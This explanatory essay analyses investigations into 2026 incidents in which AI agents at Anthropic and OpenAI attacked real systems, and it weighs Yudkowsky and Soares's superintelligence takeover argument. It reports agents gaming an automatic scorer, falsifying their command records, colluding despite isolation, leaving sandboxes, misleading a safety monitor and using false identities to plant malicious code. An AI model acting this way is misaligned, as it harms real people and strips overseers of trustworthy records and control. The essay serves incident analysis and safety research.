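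The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, has been studied much less. The model accidentally broke its own target and tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic has read the model's chain of thought and asked it questions, but has not rerun it with altered evidence. Anthropic's explanation, that the model mistook the outside systems for part of the exercise, is therefore untested.

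### How far to trust each method

Anthropic lists a weakness for every method it used:

| Method | Stated limit |
|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Models don't always write down what they are thinking |
| Asking follow-up questions | The wording of a question changes the answer |
| Translating the model's internal activity into words | The tools can make things up or give only a score for a single word |
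| Rerunning an edited record | The edits and simulated replies are imperfect, and the model may just be continuing earlier misbehaviour |

AI models also classified most of the results, and people could not check all of their verdicts.

Only the third method provides direct evidence that Mythos 5 may have privately doubted its own story. Mythos 5 mentioned a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of them, one tool's description of the model's internal activity suggested that the internet was real. The tool also sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but Mythos 5 was writing out an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only describe that text. Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own.

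The company says it still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is odd, since relying on the chain of thought misled it in July. Separately, the company says it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, which is easier to defend. A classifier that is too strict or too lenient will probably err in much the same way on both sides of a comparison. The comparisons are also the strongest evidence against the July explanation.

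A simulated version of the exercise was less useful. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. Such runs can show that a model is willing to misbehave in a simulation, but not what it would do if it saw convincing evidence that the targets were real.

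### No single cause in training

Biased reasoning may explain the attacks, but the bias itself also needs an explanation. Anthropic looked for one in how it had trained Mythos 5 and found no single root cause.

One suspicion was that training had rewarded the model for making excuses. If so, excuses should have become more common during training. But the share of Mythos 5's training episodes with mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% to 2.0%, which counts against this idea. This decline is weaker evidence about severe cases, which may have a different origin.

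Another idea is that models spend so much of their training in simulations that they learn to assume they are in one, which is usually correct during training. This would explain why Mythos 5 chose this particular excuse, but Anthropic says only that the idea may be true.

Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces the bias. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and it scored only slightly worse in safety tests. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. It later finished training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider range of these exercises. The copy scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

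The missing exercises probably made the bias worse, but this does not show where it came from. The half-trained copy had scored 5.2 before either version was finished, so the bias was already there.

Newer models have continued to improve. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (the barrier around a test environment), Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic's changes may well have worked. But suspicion of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models, which makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

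### The same model without the misconfiguration

In the same month, Mythos 5 was involved in a separate incident at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. It is useful evidence because, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains, the institute deliberately tests models with access to the open internet, so nobody had left a connection open by mistake. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents had taken action against real people and organisations. The task was to retrieve data from a simulated network. When Mythos 5 failed, it tried to get malicious code into somebody's project on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and created false identities to persuade the owner.

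AISI later ran more tests, which TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* summarises. The model often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. When AISI's researchers told it explicitly that a real person was on the other side, it attacked just as often.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the original attack. The task, the wording and the point in the episode all differed, and any of these might explain the discrepancy. Anthropic's result may hold only for one sentence in one record. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic now describes the model's conduct in the AISI case as severe, with dishonesty as well as overreach. Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents.

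### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face while its own inquiry was still going on. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

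OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Roughly 700 of these agents took part in the attack. METR had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit for the investigators and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way is likely to leave out agents that stayed away from the attack. METR raised the problem, and OpenAI eventually provided nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had selected only because the agents had used the board. METR then revised its report substantially and could estimate that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board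 had joined the attack.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous system, but it prevented METR from rerunning the model with different evidence to see how its behavior changed, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5.

### The motive that METR inferred

An obvious explanation, which Willison assumed in July, was that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

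There is good evidence for this. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal it. But they believed that the scorer would also read their records and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. Hundreds of them were already working on ways around this check when the chance to attack Hugging Face came up. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest once the intrusion revealed nothing that would help. However, its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

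OpenAI had never switched such a check on. The agents could have had full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

METR's explanation is supported by the failure of its rival and by the agents' messages to one another, which state the purpose. These messages are better evidence than a model's answers to an investigator, because an agent that lied to its collaborators about the goal would have got less help with it, but they are still the agents' own account. A direct test would be to tell new copies of the model that nobody will check how they obtained the flag. If METR is right, the copies should submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone.

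Anthropic tried a simplified version of the attack on its own models. None of the released ones carried it out, but a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. This shows that such training could produce the behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI.

The motive also does not explain why agents helped one another at the risk of failing their own tasks. One researcher suggested to METR that OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, but METR had no mandate to investigate this.

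### Records that the agents had falsified

Some of OpenAI's agents worked hard to alter the record of what they had done, which a mechanical failure such as a burst pipe cannot do. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain places where the record shows a different command from the one the agent ran.

All the falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot, such as a harmless command that returned the wrong word. The agents seem to have been testing the method. METR concedes that better forgeries would be harder to detect and that its search missed at least one agent that had used it. But it argues that these tests are far from a forgery that leaves no trace, and that it would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate quality. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents would have improved gradually and left their weaker attempts visible.

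The agents' reasons for tampering help a little in judging which parts of the record to trust. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They also showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, so these are probably more reliable than the lists of commands.

The record of the messages is less certain because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important but can't rule it out.

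### An analyst that might mislead

The transcripts were too much for three people to read in six days, since there were more than a thousand and many were millions of words long. The three gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers.

METR reports that Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving out a large part of the data for one chart. Sol also tended to side with the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked for a second review, which suggested that the first might have been too harsh. METR noticed no outright lies but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

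Anthropic found that one of its monitors, an AI model that checks records for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%. The chain of thought had the opposite effect with the internal research model, where the monitor detected the harm only because the model had mentioned it.

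Investigators could have AI analysts read each record both with and without the chain of thought, then look closely at any case where the verdicts differ. They could also slip in some records of known deception to see how many the analysts catch. Using a model from another company would at least avoid having the model under investigation review its own records.

### Tested, stated and lost

The main explanations now stand on very different footings:

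| Explanation | Support so far | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 thought it had permission | Reruns that separated it from a rival | Repeat them on the three other runs against the same company |
| Mythos 5 was honestly mistaken | Reruns count against it | Try other wordings and other points in the record |
| Mythos 5 knew that the internet was real | Weak signs in its internal activity | Check the tools on models known to be pretending |
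| Training taught Mythos 5 to assume a simulation | Stated as a possibility | Train copies with different shares of simulated tasks |
| The Hugging Face attackers wanted to fool the scorer | Their messages and reasoning | Rerun the model and say that there is no such check |
| They cooperated because of their training | One researcher's suggestion | Compare versions with and without that training |

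Outsiders cannot run the last two tests, but OpenAI encrypted the research model and did not say it had destroyed the model. Both explanations, though untested, are therefore still testable.

The evidence needed to answer other questions is probably permanently lost. Agents were already leaving each other messages in June, but OpenAI wiped the message board on 6 July when it replaced the software. METR saw one transcript from before then and has only OpenAI's assurance that it missed nothing critical. Many of the attackers also stopped simultaneously early on 12 July, and METR could not discover why, so nobody knows how they would eventually have tried to cheat. Searching the transcripts also cannot reveal whether an agent erased its traces perfectly.

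### Who investigates, and on whose terms

METR can examine an AI company's incident only if the company agrees, and on terms the two negotiate, whereas aviation has public investigators with legal powers. OpenAI set the dates METR could cover and left out both the earlier misbehaviour in training and the later break-in to its own systems. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR says the report discloses every omission important to its conclusions.

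METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its wording. It stands by its findings, but readers can't tell which sentences it softened. Any investigator that depends on companies for future invitations will have the same incentive to soften its wording.

In late July, METR had published a proposed list of questions for such an investigation. The investigation at OpenAI covered most of them but omitted three: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Without knowing how the behaviour arose, nobody can say whether OpenAI has removed the cause.

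Anthropic has promised METR more access to investigate Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic says their agreement lets METR look at records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The work was to last eight weeks at first, and METR could extend it for as long as it thought necessary. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its interpretation of the most serious case.

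By early November 2026 METR had apparently not reported on those incidents. It had published two other pieces on Anthropic, which show how much the terms of its reviews can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on far better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this assessment is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

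More access is therefore not enough if readers can't see the evidence behind the conclusions. Companies have fair reasons to keep some of that evidence secret, since details of an attack or a training method could help the wrong people. A second team with the same access could check the hidden evidence without publishing it. That team would need the model as well as the records, so a company that shuts down a model after an incident should keep a sealed copy that investigators can still run.

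## Whether the failures of more capable AI can be predicted

The investigators of the 2026 incidents could read transcripts and, in Anthropic's case, run the models again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the worst AI failure will leave nobody to investigate it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. Nobody has built such an AI, so they are explaining a kind of failure that has never happened.

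### The argument from a single try

AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could learn to align a superintelligence with enough trial and error, but that they won't get enough tries. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can safely test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction.
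2. The methods will have to work on AI that is strong enough to do both, under conditions that differ from those of the tests.
3. New engineering often fails when conditions change.
4. If alignment fails at that point, everyone dies, so nobody can correct the mistake.
5. Anyone who builds a superintelligence with today's methods should therefore expect disaster.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the gap between "before" and "after" as the central difficulty, according to a review by Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI. Adler identifies three claims behind the book's prediction that everyone would die: the superintelligence would have goals its makers did not intend, it could achieve those goals better without people, and it would be capable of killing them.

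The first of these claims relies on how companies make AI. They adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs are good, without knowing how the numbers produce those outputs. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains the book's comparison with evolution. Early humans who liked sugar found more energy-rich food and survived. Their descendants still like sweetness, but can now make sucralose, which tastes sweet and has no nutritional value. In the same way, a model trained to win people's approval might end up with a goal that only resembles their welfare, and the difference might not show until the model had the power to pursue that goal.

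Because nobody could correct the failure, it would be much worse, and developers would not get the later attempts that usually rescue a new technology. This does not make the first attempt more likely to fail. To establish that disaster is likely, the authors need to show that the changed conditions would defeat the developers' methods more often than not.

### Why they compare AI with space probes

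Space engineers also test a machine in one place and use it in another where they can't repair it. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, lists NASA's advantages with Mars Observer: experience with earlier probes, test chambers that imitated space, exact knowledge of the relevant physics, a good understanding of the hardware and years of planning. NASA still lost the spacecraft. No test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

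This example supports the argument only if the leaking oxidiser was the cause. The investigation board could not rule out a short circuit in the power supply. A defect like that has little to do with new conditions, and engineers might have caught it on the ground.

Yudkowsky's other probe, Viking 1, is a better example of how a plan for correcting mistakes can fail. Its engineers could not repair it by hand on Mars, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Developers who plan to retrain or switch off a misbehaving AI are also relying on a mechanism that can break. But Viking 1 had already worked on Mars for six years, so the example also shows that engineers can succeed for a long time in a place they cannot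 reach.

As Adler points out, NASA could at least pay for another probe.

### Would smaller failures come first?

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that there will be a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that nobody can stop. Developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. If capabilities grow gradually, the last systems that are safe to test will closely resemble the first dangerous ones, so failures in the safe systems will be precedents for failures in the dangerous ones.

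Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online supplement that an AI people can safely test operates "under a different regime". Kraus suspects they are assuming a sudden jump in intelligence, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. *The Problem*, an essay presenting MIRI's view, says this could happen because an AI that improves itself may also get better at improving itself. A reader who commented on *The Problem* thought that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover look about a third as likely. This is a personal judgement, but it suggests that much can depend on how long the transition lasts.

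One of Yudkowsky's answers doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capability. He compares AI developers with the French army, which built the Maginot Line of forts after the First World War. In 1940 German troops came through the Ardennes forest, which the line did not cover. They arrived gradually, one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences after seeing the first. So gradual progress helps only if developers can learn from a failure and change their methods before the next, more capable system arrives.

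His other answer is that a system's opportunities can change even if its intelligence doesn't. Lending somebody ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten dollars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of honest people and 97% of clever thieves would return it. If someone is equally likely to be honest or a clever thief, a returned loan raises the probability that they are honest only to about 50.5%. A hundred more loans of ten dollars would not help much if clever thieves always wait for a larger sum.

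This is a serious problem for anyone who judges AI by its good behaviour in tests. But researchers can do more than observe that behaviour. Anthropic changed the evidence that Mythos 5 had received, reran the model and found that its actions did not depend on its beliefs in the way it had claimed. Researchers can also train a model to have a bad motive and check whether their methods detect it. Such experiments can distinguish an honest model from one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave, unless a more capable model can recognise these experiments too.

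### The choice of comparisons

People who want to show that ambitious projects fail will naturally pick failures. A fairer sample would include every project that had to work the first time. Records of first rocket launches include both successes and failures, and many of the launches succeeded, especially those by experienced developers. Yudkowsky himself says that space probes succeed more often than not, so their record alone can't show that a first superintelligence would probably fail.

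Instead of relying on that record, he argues that if even NASA can fail, we should expect AI companies to do much worse, because they understand their systems far less well than NASA understood fuel lines. He also says that careful engineers refuse projects that are beyond them. An aerospace engineer would not agree to build a contagious virus that stops ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of how it would work. On this view, the successful probes are a selected sample, since engineers attempted them only when they had strong reasons to think they would work.

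Kraus thinks the comparisons may mislead in other ways. The authors acknowledge in their supplement that some analogies make alignment look easier, then list ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons came from explosives that were already deadly, whereas the predecessors of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. He also questions the comparison with evolution, because no engineer could pause evolution, test its products and change its course.

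These objections weaken the analogies, but they don't show that alignment is easy. Companies can pause training and test a model, but two that did so in 2026 still failed to predict what their models would do. Readers who reject every analogy must also reject the favourable ones, which leaves them with evidence from AI itself.

### Whether people could still correct the mistake

Kraus does not think a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily win, because intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could protect their models from theft, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and fast, cheap AI monitors could watch for signs of malice. There might also be billions of other AI agents with reasons to stop a rogue one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might join forces against people.

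The 2026 incidents provide some evidence on both points. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, so the monitor missed most of what the model did. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, a search of the records found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. This supports the reply only weakly. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model with similar tasks, so their cooperation shows little about whether models from rival companies would cooperate.

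As a more general answer, Adler considers detecting that alignment has failed and switching the system off before it can escape. By the authors' logic, the detector would then have to work on the first attempt that matters. Adler says he is torn, because it seems possible to gain some safety this way. The off switch would add safety if it failed independently of alignment. If each had a 20% chance of failing, the chance that both fail would be 4%. But a capable AI that wants to stay on would try to make them fail together, which could raise that chance to nearly 20%.

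### An explanation of something that has not happened

Yudkowsky and Soares's account is also untested, because the event it explains lies in the future. They reply by distinguishing "hard calls" from "easy calls". Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, though nobody can predict how each molecule will move. Likewise, anyone can predict that a person will lose to Stockfish, a strong chess program, without knowing which moves it will make. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that people would lose to a superintelligence.

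The distinction is sound. The Soviet engineers who launched four Mars probes in 1973, for example, could forecast serious failures without knowing which transistor would fail first. But they had seen transistor leads corrode, just as people have seen many ice cubes melt and Stockfish win many games. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a mechanism but have no comparable record of outcomes. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. The proposed mechanism may be enough to make disaster a serious possibility, but it can't support that estimate.

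### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

The incidents of 2026 are partial precedents. The models were not superintelligent, but they pursued a goal against their makers' wishes, outside the environment meant to contain them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR on the loss of control over AI, was one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After their report came out in August, she wrote that much of what she had believed beforehand was wrong.

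She found hundreds of separate agents working together, when she had assumed that a few had broken out separately or that one had launched several helpers. She had read news reports that agents were leaving each other notes, but thought the reporters might have misunderstood the summaries that agents write of their own work. The agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked, while she had thought they were trying to steal the answers to their test. She also hadn't expected agents to risk their own tasks to help the others, or to work so hard at falsifying their records.

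She was surprised partly because OpenAI had said so little in public. She was correcting a false picture of an event that had already happened, which anyone with the transcripts could have corrected sooner, so this part of her surprise did not come from a failed forecast about AI. But she also found agents making sophisticated attempts to cover up their misbehaviour, which she and her colleagues had not seen before the investigation.

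The agents that volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs were giving up less than a word like "sacrifice" suggests, although they still helped others when they had nothing to gain. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra explained that many of them thought the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen a flag they had no legitimate way of knowing. One agent with plenty of its budget left agreed after reasoning that its prospects might already be close to nothing. The agent that had first suggested such experiments backed out when its own turn came.

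Cotra concluded that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that people knew about six months earlier. In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test so that it would pass. Nobody has a scale for distance to a takeover, so the 50% mainly conveys her alarm.

She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, by about the end of February 2027. From there, they might draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control the company. Her date covers only when agents will be able to set up the operation, not whether they will do so or when the later steps might follow. The investigation did not change her expectation that capabilities would advance very quickly, but it did change her view of what agents would try to do and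 how well they would cooperate.

She also said that there may never be another warning as clear. The agents at OpenAI were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and later ones might try to fool people. If so, smaller failures could happen before a large one and still not serve as precedents, because nobody would notice them. Kraus's objection assumes that people will both survive the earlier failures and notice them.

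### People who drew other lessons

Some people were not surprised. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, titled her article *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, though she published it a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when that was easier to say. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander could not understand why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been so shaken by something the literature on AI risk had led people to expect.

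A book Yudkowsky and Soares published before the attack describes a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model found that its target had not been switched on. The model found an opening the organisers had left by mistake and started the target itself. Yudkowsky and Soares took this as an early sign that AI would pursue its goals with great persistence, and the 2026 agents did. The correct prediction supports their claim about persistence, but not the much larger claim that persistent AI will kill everyone. OpenAI had known about o1's behaviour long before its later agents got out, which also shows that a precedent is useful only if developers act on it.

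The economist Tyler Cowen thought people were overlooking reasons for reassurance. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), he acknowledged a reason to worry more, since the attack came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected. But he also saw reasons to worry less, because a Chinese model had apparently defended Hugging Face well and, as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. He thought it was indeterminate whether people should worry more or less overall.

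Alexander replied that the defence had never happened. OpenAI's agents succeeded, and the Chinese model only analysed the records afterwards, without identifying the culprit. He also argued that the lack of harm was not reassuring, just as a patient whose first symptom of cancer is a mild cough should not conclude that cancer is mild.

Cowen is right that a harmless first incident is some evidence that such incidents are harmless, but the evidence is weak because people who expect AI to become dangerous also expect the early cases to be mild. For example, they might give a harmless first incident an 80% chance, while people who think AI escapes will always be harmless would give it 100%. Someone who started at 50% for each view should then move to about 44% for the view that AI will become dangerous. Alexander's comparison also has a weakness, because doctors know that cancer gets worse from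 following millions of patients, and nobody has followed even one AI system to superintelligence.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who worries about misaligned AI, warned in July against claiming too much. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models involved no alignment training, in which case their behaviour could not show that such training fails. His warning applies less to Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 for release and tested its safety.

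Others denied that there was anything to learn from the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes readers who called it a marketing stunt or said that a program without intentions can't go rogue. Those who call it marketing have to explain why a company would advertise its products by admitting that it had lost control of them. A program can break into someone's computers whether or not it has intentions.

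### What both sides accept

Yudkowsky and Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, agree that tests on weaker AI are imperfect evidence about superintelligence, but they disagree about how much those tests can reduce the risk. Much of the quarrel is instead about the claim that such tests can teach nothing, which neither side believes. Critics have sometimes attributed that claim to Yudkowsky, who replies that earlier probes did help NASA, but not enough to save Mars Observer. Yudkowsky's supporters accused Marks of misrepresenting Yudkowsky, and Marks responded that he accepts that some attempts must not fail.

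Marks describes a series of increases in AI capability, each with some chance of irreversible disaster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are five steps, each with a 10% risk. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If work on weaker systems halves the risk at each step, the total falls to about 23%. But if the lessons from that work stop applying at the last step, and the risk there is 90%, the total is about 92%, even with only a 5% risk at each of the first four steps. Marks expects preparation to make a substantial difference, and he thinks Yudkowsky has not adequately explained why it wouldn't. Neither of them has measured how well lessons from weaker systems apply to more capable ones.

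Yudkowsky and a commenter on his essay disagree about who has the burden of proof. Yudkowsky wants engineers to show that a dangerous machine will work before they build it. The commenter replied that forecasters can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who predicts that one future step will be completely different has to argue for it.

Both demands are reasonable because they apply to different claims. Someone who says disaster is nearly certain needs evidence for that claim, and a company that says its next system is safe needs evidence for its own. If neither has it, the risk is unknown, and people still have to decide what to do. Adler isn't sure the book is right, but thinks even a 1% or 2% chance of extinction would be intolerable if people could do anything about it. Kraus also considers even a small chance arguably too high, though he is more open than the book's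 authors to measures short of the international ban they want on superintelligence research. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus called for a slowdown or a pause simply because nobody can guarantee that such incidents won't happen again.

### What would change their minds

Yudkowsky should become more hopeful if methods developed on one generation of AI keep working on much more capable ones, especially where the models have real opportunities to do harm and no sign that anyone is watching. Researchers would have to publish their predictions beforehand so that nobody could explain away the failures. Anthropic's recent models show the difficulty on a small scale. Each new version of Mythos 5 strayed outside a weakened sandbox less often, which would encourage a critic of the book, but Yudkowsky would worry that the latest version also suspected more often that it was in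 a test.

If he answers every such success by saying that superintelligence will be different, his forecast can't be tested until superintelligence exists. He could avoid this by naming a smaller increase in capability at which he expects today's methods to fail.

Kraus and Marks should become more worried if safety methods that worked well on one generation suddenly fail on the next, or if investigators discover a serious failure only long after it began. They could also say in advance how many such failures would persuade them. Otherwise they can keep treating each failure as a useful warning until one happens that people don't survive.

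Cotra's forecast will be easier to check, but waiting alone won't be enough. If nobody finds a hidden operation by the end of February 2027, there may be none, or the agents may have hidden it well. A company could learn more by telling an agent to set up a hidden operation in a sealed copy of the company's systems, then seeing whether security staff who don't know about the exercise can find it. If they find it every time, her forecast was probably too early. If they ever miss it, agents can already do what she feared, though the exercise would not show whether they would do it without being told.
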